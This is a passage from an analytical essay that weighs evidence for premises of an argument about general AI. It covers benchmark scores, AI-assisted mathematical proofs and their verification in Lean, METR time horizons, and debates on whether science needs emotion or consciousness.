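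Transfer can also be harmful. Hardy and colleagues found that as models grew, they could improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study, models with optional extended reasoning did better without it on a multiple-choice version of the written pattern test. Long chains of thought help with olympiad problems, but on this test they seemed to give the models more chances to make mistakes in their reasoning.

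### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

The tests most relevant to premise 3 use problems that the system hasn't practised. Chollet designed his coloured-grid puzzles for this purpose, and most people do well at them without preparation. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 of the original puzzles to 40 people under supervision and 220 people online. Participants had up to three attempts at each and solved about 90% and 80% of them respectively. (The online figure leaves out people who solved ten or fewer.)

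The participants started their answers more quickly as they went on, but their accuracy fell slightly. They were getting used to the format rather than learning to find rules, so their success depended on abilities they already had. When they were wrong, many gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that they had found a different rule and applied it correctly.

AI systems eventually did well on the original puzzles, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Language models that answered without extended reasoning scored 0% at first, and reasoning models scored only a few per cent. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77%.

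ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal for themselves. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people could solve all the games, while the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one version of the test and 99.9% on another, both on the same day.

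Astra's two scores came from different harnesses, the software that shows a model each screen, records what has happened and passes the model's move to the game. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the 62.7% came from its Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The 99.9% came from a harness that let Astra use features OpenAI had designed for managing context, the information available to a model when it chooses its next move.

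Context matters a great deal in a game without instructions. A model may discover in the first minute that a red square opens a door and need that fact much later. If the fact is no longer in the model's context, or is buried under hundreds of old screens, the model may have to rediscover it. Better context management could therefore raise the score considerably without any change to the model's weights.

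The foundation rightly uses the 62.7% figure to compare Astra with other models. It is reasonable to count the whole system when asking what machines can do, since people also do better with a notebook. The 99.9% figure is strong evidence of generality if OpenAI's features work equally well on other long tasks, but much weaker evidence if they suit these games in particular.

Even the lower score is hard to explain if language models can only repeat solutions they have seen. But the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% took less than six months, and developers knew throughout what kind of game the test contained. They could have built thousands of similar games for their models to practise on, which is what Chollet meant by buying skill. The games in the test may have been new to Astra, but the scores don't show how much it had practised on similar ones.

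## What AI has done in science and engineering

Unsolved research problems are a harder test of premise 3 than most benchmarks. A company can prepare a model for an unfamiliar video game by building similar games, but it can't train a model on an answer nobody has found. Unsolved problems also bear on premise 6, because a problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades roughly marks the limit of human ability so far.

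How much a result proves depends on how people can check it. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and tests can catch many of the errors in a program. But checking a claim about an enzyme requires an experiment, and no program can check whether a research question was worth asking.

### Hard problems with known answers

FrontierMath is an Epoch AI benchmark of difficult mathematics problems with definite answers that a program can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system scored about 5%. Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

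The two scores come from different sets, but the corrections can't explain the rise. They dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and even if 42% of the original Tier 4 had been impossible to get right, a perfect system would have scored 58%. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI, which makes Astra, paid for the original benchmark and had access to almost all of its questions.

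AI does much worse on problems nobody has solved. FrontierMath Erdős has 68 open problems, and AI solved two of them, about 3%, in the official run.

### How a computer checks a proof

The most important AI proofs of 2026 came with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, uses basic axioms to check that an argument has no gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. A language model can therefore produce thousands of faulty arguments without doing any harm, as long as people accept only arguments that pass the kernel's check.

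Lean checks a proof only against the exact statement in the file. If someone defined "prime" to mean "odd", Lean could accept a proof about odd numbers that its author presented as a theorem about primes. So a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians care about. Lean also doesn't check whether an accompanying paper in English describes the same proof.

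### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, chose seven "Millennium" problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. One is to determine whether, under these equations, the flow of an incompressible three-dimensional fluid always stays smooth if it starts smooth. The alternative is a blow-up, in which the speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Real water can't do this, so a blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

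In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and responds to a smooth outside force. A vortex forms in the fluid, stretches, and spins faster as it shrinks. Some terms in the equations become enormous but cancel exactly, so the force stays smooth and the energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased model, found the proof in about 88 hours. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages.

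OpenAI's staff steered the work throughout. They chose the problem and told some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved the Euler equations, a simpler version without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on, including to the group that succeeded.

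Human mathematicians had already made progress on related equations. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up an approach devised by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. On 15 August, with the help of language models, they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours about their work, and knowing that someone has probably solved a problem is useful.

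Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had also drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge kept in Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the work before publication. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Outsiders have no evidence for this beyond the company's own statements.

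GPT-6 Astra helped put the proof into Lean, and it passed Lean's check. There is more doubt about the accompanying paper. In September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified its 166 pages. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Institute has said the problem has "apparently been settled" but is taking its time over the review.

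The version with an outside force is therefore probably solved, and the code is the main evidence for this. Whether a fluid can blow up with no force acting on it is less certain. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper in November claiming that it can, but they did not release a file of numerical data that others need in order to check a key step.

### Hundreds of results at once

OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 6 October, in 372 groups of results. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answered one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems, and some of those successes were only partial. The number of attempts matters because readers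 can't tell from a list of successes how often a system fails.

OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single agent answering a single prompt. If so, people did little except choose the problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised treating such claims as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem. Sutherland's doubt is about how much the model did alone, which does not affect whether the proofs are valid.

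Many of the manuscripts have Lean versions. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that he downloaded them all and found them internally consistent, though he didn't understand the mathematics. Someone who does still has to check that each formal statement matches the problem it is supposed to solve. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that one result would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

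Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. Solving the Clay problem requires proving first that the theory is mathematically sound, and then that it predicts no massless particles. The model dealt only with the first part. Five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean version matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which was still unreleased when Mint published *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

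This proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI's main contribution was to carry out a very complicated programme that too few people had time for. Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the second part of the problem and guesses that a solution is far off.

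### The Riemann hypothesis

A well-known formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. The true count is sometimes above the estimate and sometimes below it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of these errors to the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero. He thought that all these points, except some that mathematicians call trivial, lie on a single line. If he was right, the errors are as small as possible.

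In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but it did improve a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the points lie on the line, and Anthropic reported that Claude had raised this to 67.2%. Scientific American, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, judged the hypothesis itself no closer to a solution. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

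Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work to a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

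One of the proof's central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,024 must either be zero or have a size of at least 1,024. Showing that it isn't zero gives a minimum for its size, and a separate argument may give a maximum. The proof applies this idea to much more complicated objects, built through a long chain of transformations. Each extra transformation makes the objects more divisible but also adds to the error, and Claude worked out how long the chain should be to balance the two.

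Outsiders have checked this result more thoroughly than the Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof. The statement came from Lean's shared mathematical library, where experts had already examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

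Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that this also passed independent checks. (It adds that Alpöge was joking when he gave the length of the written proof as more than 250,000 pages, a figure that many news reports repeated.)

People have checked the proof much more thoroughly than they have understood it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page account, but it leaves several intermediate results without a readable proof. In December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note on the central argument that omits most of the technical detail, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Two longer accounts exceed 1,000 pages each, but AI wrote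 much of them and nobody has completed an independent human review.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Alpöge's code isn't a proof by that definition, but it still gives very strong grounds for believing the hypothesis. The general-intelligence argument concerns what a system can work out, so the objection has more force against the idea that AI already does everything a great mathematician does. Almost nobody doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians mainly wanted a proof for the new ideas it might contain.

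### Comparison with the best mathematicians

The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years when Alpöge and Claude built their formal proof in about six weeks. This is good evidence for premise 6, at least for problems already stated precisely.

A human proof may have been on the way. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete one on the same day, after almost 12 years of work without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford University, considered it credible and without major gaps. It is less than 1,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. If his proof holds up, the AI's advantage on this problem was speed rather than an ability that humans lack.

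It is also hard to say which humans to compare these systems with. Ten thousand agents working around the clock are more like an entire profession than a single mathematician, and OpenAI's researchers estimated the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort in millions of dollars. Alpöge is an accomplished mathematician, so his result shows what an expert and a model can do together. Claude Fable 5 worked more independently, and at lower cost, on his disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra. Another mathematician suggested the problem, and the model worked on it during the football World Cup final in July. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have since verified the answer.

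### Laboratory science

Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. To check a model's hypothesis about how an enzyme works, somebody has to obtain the enzyme and test it. That can take months, and a failed experiment may mean that the hypothesis was wrong or only that the sample was contaminated.

It can also be hard to tell whether an idea came from the AI or from the researchers using it. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed something useful, but it had more to work from than the published literature. Measuring its contribution would require a record of what the researchers told it and what it added.

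In a case from 2025, an AI system proposed an explanation that researchers had already confirmed by experiment. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by taking tails from several kinds of virus, which let the DNA enter more kinds of cell. Before publishing this, the group asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system based on Gemini, how the DNA spreads, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first. The experiments were independent of the AI, so they confirm its answer. But the AI had access to an earlier paper from the group that described how the DNA uses viral tails. The remaining step was much smaller than the whole discovery, and the researchers had already identified the question worth asking.

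AlphaFold passed a cleaner test in 2020, when the organisers of a contest compared its predictions with protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Many of the predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. This independently confirmed that AlphaFold could do work beyond any human's ability, but AlphaFold is a narrow system, so the result supports premise 6 and not premise 3.

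### Software engineering

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. AI agents working under a single engineer ported it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. No engineer could rewrite that much code by hand in that time.

A port suits AI particularly well because engineers can check the new program by running it and the old one on the same input and comparing the outputs. They also don't need to find out what users want or decide which features to drop, which takes up much of the time in ordinary software development. Anthropic owns Bun and sells programming agents, so it has an interest in the result.

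Evidence from ordinary software development is less impressive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. This is probably because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes four days of coding and six days of planning, review and testing. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, it takes about 1.4 days and the whole release takes 7.4, so a team can make about 35% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the increase would be only 67%.

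Some of the extra code may also have little value. A developer who can produce a feature in an hour may build one that nobody asked for, which would help explain the missing downloads. Orders from managers can also inflate the figures. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied a firm that had told its developers to double their output. Developers given such a target can meet it by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, so an increase in their output doesn't show how much the tools helped.

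### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a system can complete. It first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software, and a program can usually score them. METR then fits a curve to the system's successes and failures, which has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

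Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the system should succeed half the time. If b is 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon should complete about two-thirds of eight-hour tasks, but only a third of 32-hour ones. It should reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of four hours or less. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can rely on the system to do two days' work. The 16 hours also refers to a person's working time, and the system may finish much sooner.

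| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and predate a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The correction is small compared with the rise from minutes to many hours.

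METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, because its current tasks can't measure them properly. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test take 16 hours each and b is 1. Completing eight of them gives a system an estimated horizon of 64 hours and completing nine gives it 144, so a single lucky success would more than double the estimate. To measure longer horizons, METR needs tasks that the best systems often fail, and a skilled person must spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

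### Research without an answer key

Even if AI could reliably complete METR tasks that take people several weeks, it might still be unable to do research, because those tasks come with a goal and a way to tell success from failure, and scientists often have neither. People chose the Millennium problems long before AI attempted them, after generations of mathematicians had turned vague curiosity about fluids or primes into exact questions.

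Claude's improvement to the bound on zeta zeros is a small exception. Claude had set out to prove the whole hypothesis and instead made progress on a problem within reach, as researchers often do. But mathematicians already considered that bound important, so Claude didn't have to judge whether anyone would care about the result.

Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The original authors assessed both results and rejected them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

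This is the clearest evidence that doing the technical work of research and reaching a sound conclusion are different skills. An agent gets an error message when its program crashes, but not when its experiment fails to answer the question. The agents also didn't have to choose the questions, which may be harder still. However, two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since July. The judges had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, so they may have been hard to convince that a different approach was good.

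## Whether science and engineering need emotion or consciousness

Some neuroscientists think people can't make good decisions without emotion, and others link consciousness to the flexible reasoning that science requires. If a machine needed either one to do science, premise 7 of the general-intelligence argument would be false.

MIRI writes that artificial intelligence "need not imply" artificial consciousness or emotions. Premise 7 requires only that problem-solving can work without them. MIRI's phrase could also mean that a brilliant chemist who feels nothing is logically possible, but this proves little, because a chemist who lives without oxygen is logically possible too. Or it could mean that present AI systems have no feelings or experiences. The argument doesn't depend on that, because a conscious machine could be just as good at chemistry.

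### Elliot and the Iowa gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described the best-known case of impaired emotion in *Descartes' Error* (1994). A patient he called Elliot had done well at work until he developed a brain tumour, which surgeons removed along with damaged frontal lobe tissue. Elliot still scored well on tests of intelligence, memory and language, but he could no longer hold down a job. He might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date or by size. He lost his savings in a business venture that friends had warned him against, and two marriages ended in divorce. When Damasio's team described a social problem to him, he listed many sensible responses, then admitted that he still wouldn't know what to do. He also noticed that he no longer reacted to things that had once upset him.

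Damasio explained this with the somatic-marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain links it to the unpleasant bodily state that followed. The next time that option comes up, a trace of that state, such as sweating palms, marks it as bad before the person has worked out why. Someone without these markers has to deliberate over every option and may never reach a decision.

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published a test of this kind of decision, which psychologists call the Iowa gambling task. Players start with $2,000 of play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Nobody tells them that two of the decks lose money in the long run:

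| | Each bad deck | Each good deck |
|---|---|---|
| Win on every card | $100 | $50 |
| Total losses in ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result of ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, kept returning to the bad ones.

In 1997 the same group tested ten healthy people and six such patients while measuring how much their skin sweated. After about ten cards, the healthy players began to sweat before choosing from a bad deck. After 20 cards, none of them could say what was going on. By about the 50th card they had a hunch, and by the 80th, seven of the ten could explain which decks were bad. They had begun to make good choices before they could explain why. The patients never sweated in advance. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad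 but still chose badly, which suggests that knowing the right answer is not always enough to make someone act on it.

Maia and McClelland (2004) doubted that the healthy players had known so little, because the original researchers had asked only broad questions, such as what the player thought was going on. They gave 20 healthy people the same task but asked them to rate each deck and estimate what it paid. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, often before they consistently chose them. Bodily signals may still have helped, but the original experiment no longer shows that they guided people who had no conscious knowledge of the decks.

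Another problem is that the bad decks pay well at first, so players learn to prefer them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients' main difficulty may therefore have been abandoning a choice that used to pay.

The sweating seems to reflect how much is at stake, not whether the choice is a bad one. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues changed the payments so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still learned to prefer the good decks, but they now sweated more before choosing from them.

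Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) reviewed this research and concluded that it didn't establish the causal chain in Damasio's theory. The brain might evaluate a deck first and make the skin sweat as a result. If signals from the body were necessary for good choices, people who receive fewer of them should choose badly. But studies of people with spinal injuries or a failing autonomic nervous system (which controls sweating and heart rate) had found little or no impairment.

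Elliot's good test scores also don't prove that only his emotions had changed, because people with frontal damage can keep a normal IQ and still lose much of their ability to reason about new problems. Patients like him show that someone can know a great deal and still run their life badly, but it is much less certain that a lack of feeling is the cause.

### Feelings or a way of assigning value

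Even if Damasio is right that people can't choose well without feelings, a machine might be able to, provided it has some other way of ranking its options. In the Iowa task, a simple program that nobody would say has feelings could take ten cards from each deck, calculate the averages and then stick to one of the best decks. It would break even on the first 40 cards and earn $1,500 on the other 60.

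Research is much harder to program this way, because a scientist may wait ten years to find out whether a question was worth asking. A machine would need to estimate a question's value from weak and delayed evidence, and revise the estimate as work went on. Reinforcement learning can train such estimates where the rewards are clear, but this only partly solves the problem for open-ended science.

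The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argued in *Do Intelligent Robots Need Emotion?* (2017) that intelligent robots do need emotion. He wrote that emotion and reasoning are not separate in the brain, where the same networks combine perception, attention, motivation and choice. He concluded that engineers should build something like emotion into the whole design of a robot instead of adding an "emotion module" at the end. For example, when a robot surveying a damaged building hears a cry for help, it may have to abandon its map, move faster, and ignore sounds it would normally attend to. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had made the related argument in 1967 that a system with several goals and limited processing power needs a way to interrupt one goal when another becomes urgent.

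These are good reasons to expect that a capable machine will need priorities and interruptions, but not that it must feel afraid. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, define emotion by two functions: interpreting a situation in light of what matters to the individual, and then reorganising attention, decision-making and action. Their definition doesn't require facial expressions, bodily arousal or conscious feeling, and they count the fear of a crowd, which has no single body, as a real emotion.

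Under that definition, a machine that does science in a changing world may well need emotion. This does not refute Premise 7, which is only about human-like emotion, but Elliot's case is still relevant. An engineer who copied a person's knowledge and reasoning but left out whatever ranks the options might build a machine that could describe every possible experiment but not choose among them.

### What people can do without awareness

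In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a man, D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation. He reported seeing nothing in most of the left half of his field of view. But when the researchers persuaded him to guess, he pointed to lights there and told an X from an O far more often than expected by chance. Weiskrantz called this blindsight. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues studied a man whose strokes had destroyed his visual cortex on both sides. He walked down a cluttered corridor without a stick and avoided every obstacle, though he said he could see none of them.

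*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient with a different kind of brain damage who could not report the angle of a slot but could post a card through it. The patient failed when researchers removed the slot from view before the attempt. So the patient could use vision without awareness to guide a movement in progress, but could not retain the information for later.

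Other experiments have found similar limits. In 2008 Persaud and Cowey asked a man with blindsight to name the place where a light had *not* appeared. He could do this in the normal part of his visual field, but in the blind part he tended to name the place where the light had appeared. The light influenced his answer, but he couldn't use that information to override his automatic response.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, give two further examples:

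- **Trace conditioning.** People can learn to blink at a tone that overlaps with a puff of air to the eye without noticing the connection. If a gap of a second or two separates them, people seem to learn only when they are aware of it.
- **The local-global test.** A sleeping brain reacts when a B follows a run of As. If people have heard the sequence AAAAB many times, AAAAA becomes the surprise, although each A merely repeats the last one. Detecting this seems to require consciousness.

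Science depends on holding information over time, resisting the obvious answer and noticing patterns across many observations. If people can do these things only when conscious, perhaps a machine must be conscious to do them too.

The experiments don't establish that conclusion. Researchers usually decide whether someone was conscious of a stimulus by asking them, and the brain mechanisms that let people report information may be the same ones that let them remember and reason with it. If they are, damage to those mechanisms would remove both the report and the reasoning, whether or not the experience itself contributed to the reasoning. Some philosophers, including Ian Phillips, also think that people with blindsight have faint conscious vision that they hesitate to report. If so, blindsight is poor evidence of what people can do without experience.

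### Access to information and experience

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action, from phenomenal consciousness, which means subjective experience. Premise 7 concerns phenomenal consciousness. Nobody who makes the general-intelligence argument claims that a machine could do science with information it had no access to.

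Juliani and colleagues argue that access consciousness and general intelligence are closely connected. They use Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning of new skills, and examine three theories:

- According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised systems, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. A workspace of this kind would let old skills combine for a new task.
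- Information generation theory holds that people are conscious of a model of the world that the brain generates, and not of raw input from the senses. The same model can simulate events that haven't happened, so people can try out a plan in imagination.
- In attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. This helps it redirect attention when a new problem requires something different.

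Each theory describes a function that would help a system learn in many domains. Juliani and colleagues combine all three functions in an account of mental time travel, the ability to imagine oneself in past or future events. They suggest that a machine with this ability would be more general. But they limit their claim to access consciousness, and point out that one can at least imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person and experiences nothing.

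Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, argue that what a system does is completely separate from what it experiences. They rely on integrated information theory, which assigns each physical system an amount of consciousness, Φ (phi). According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Φ measures how much the whole system influences its parts while they keep their distinct functions. Φ depends on physical cause and effect, so computers with different hardware can have different Φ even when they run the same program.

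Findlay and colleagues studied pairs of small systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic computer that simulated the other perfectly. The two had the same function but, according to the theory, not the same experience. The researchers showed that this result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does. A digital computer could therefore reproduce everything a human scientist does, possibly by simulating the neurons one by one, without reproducing the scientist's experience.

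If integrated information theory is right, these calculations strongly support premise 7. But they assume the theory rather than test it, and in 2023 more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth separates intelligence from consciousness for a different reason. He suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. Brains evolved to keep temperature, blood chemistry and other bodily conditions within the narrow limits needed for survival, and Seth thinks the most basic experiences come from that regulation. A computer has no body to maintain in this way. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, summarises biological naturalism as the view that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate. On this view, an AI system could become extremely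 intelligent and still have no experiences.

These theories disagree about which machines could be conscious, but most of them leave the general-intelligence argument intact. If consciousness is only a certain way of sharing information, as global workspace theory holds, then a machine that shares information that way would be conscious. General intelligence might then be impossible without consciousness, which would make premise 7 false, strictly speaking, but would not prevent anyone from building the machine.

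Consciousness would be an obstacle only if problem-solving required it and machines couldn't have it. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of rules can prove, that this insight requires consciousness, and that no computer can reproduce it. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are evidence against this view. Penrose could reply that the systems found the proofs without understanding them, but that would mean finding proofs doesn't require that kind of understanding.

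### Searle's objection

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, titled *What Your Computer Can't Know*, the philosopher John Searle argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives of their own, because these require consciousness. A chess computer, he wrote, doesn't know that it is playing chess, and its electrical states count as moves only because people interpret them that way. He concluded that a machine with no motives could not decide to rise up against anyone.

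Searle may be right about what should be called a "belief", but that doesn't affect what a machine can do. A bridge designed with a calculator's sums will still stand even if the calculator's output counts as addition only because an observer interprets it that way. The same applies to motives, because an unconscious program that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal has the same effects as a conscious one that chooses the same actions.

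In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that greater-than-human intelligence doesn't require subjective experience, though they expect a machine that intelligent to be very good at modelling itself. They compare it to a submarine, which moves through water without swimming as people do, and a robot arm, which works without blood. They accept that consciousness may be an important part of how humans do so much, just as blood is important to a human arm.

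The analogies illustrate the claim but don't prove it. Engineers can replace blood with electric power because they know what blood does for an arm, but nobody knows what experience does for a brain, or whether it does anything beyond the access to information that comes with it. Machines that already solve hard problems are better evidence, although that evidence would be weaker if the machines were conscious.

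Magnus Vinding raises a narrower objection in *Consciousness*. Bostrom defined superintelligence as outdoing the best humans in practically every field, including scientific creativity and general wisdom. Vinding replies that an unconscious system couldn't meet this definition, because it would have no idea what suffering is like and so couldn't judge how much it matters. He adds that such a system also couldn't contribute its own observations to the science of consciousness.

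Vinding has a point about observations, but people often study things they can't experience. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist, had no colour vision and did respected research on how people see. He could rely on other people's reports, and so could a machine. Ethics is a harder case, since knowing that people call an experience terrible may not be the same as understanding why it is. Even if Vinding is right about ethics, his objection doesn't extend to chemistry or aircraft design, and the general-intelligence argument is mainly about science and engineering.

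### A workspace inside a language model

In July 2026 Anthropic published evidence that something like a global workspace had developed in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal activity that the model could put into words, whether or not it went on to do so. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and they measured how a small change in one layer affects what the model is likely to write now or later. Leaving out some normalising steps, their method is:

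scores = W × J × h

- h is the model's activity at one layer, as a list of numbers.
- J is the effect that a small change in h has on the final layer, averaged over 1,000 pieces of text.
- W converts activity in the final layer into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary.

The highest scores show what the model is ready to talk about. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the model's activity that holds this content the J-space. When they told the model to calculate 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space.

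They could also change the contents of the J-space. While Claude was reading a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". When questioned, Claude said the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's currency before the euro, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The information that controlled its automatic writing was evidently separate from what it could report and reason about, much as vision in blindsight can guide a movement that the patient can't explain.

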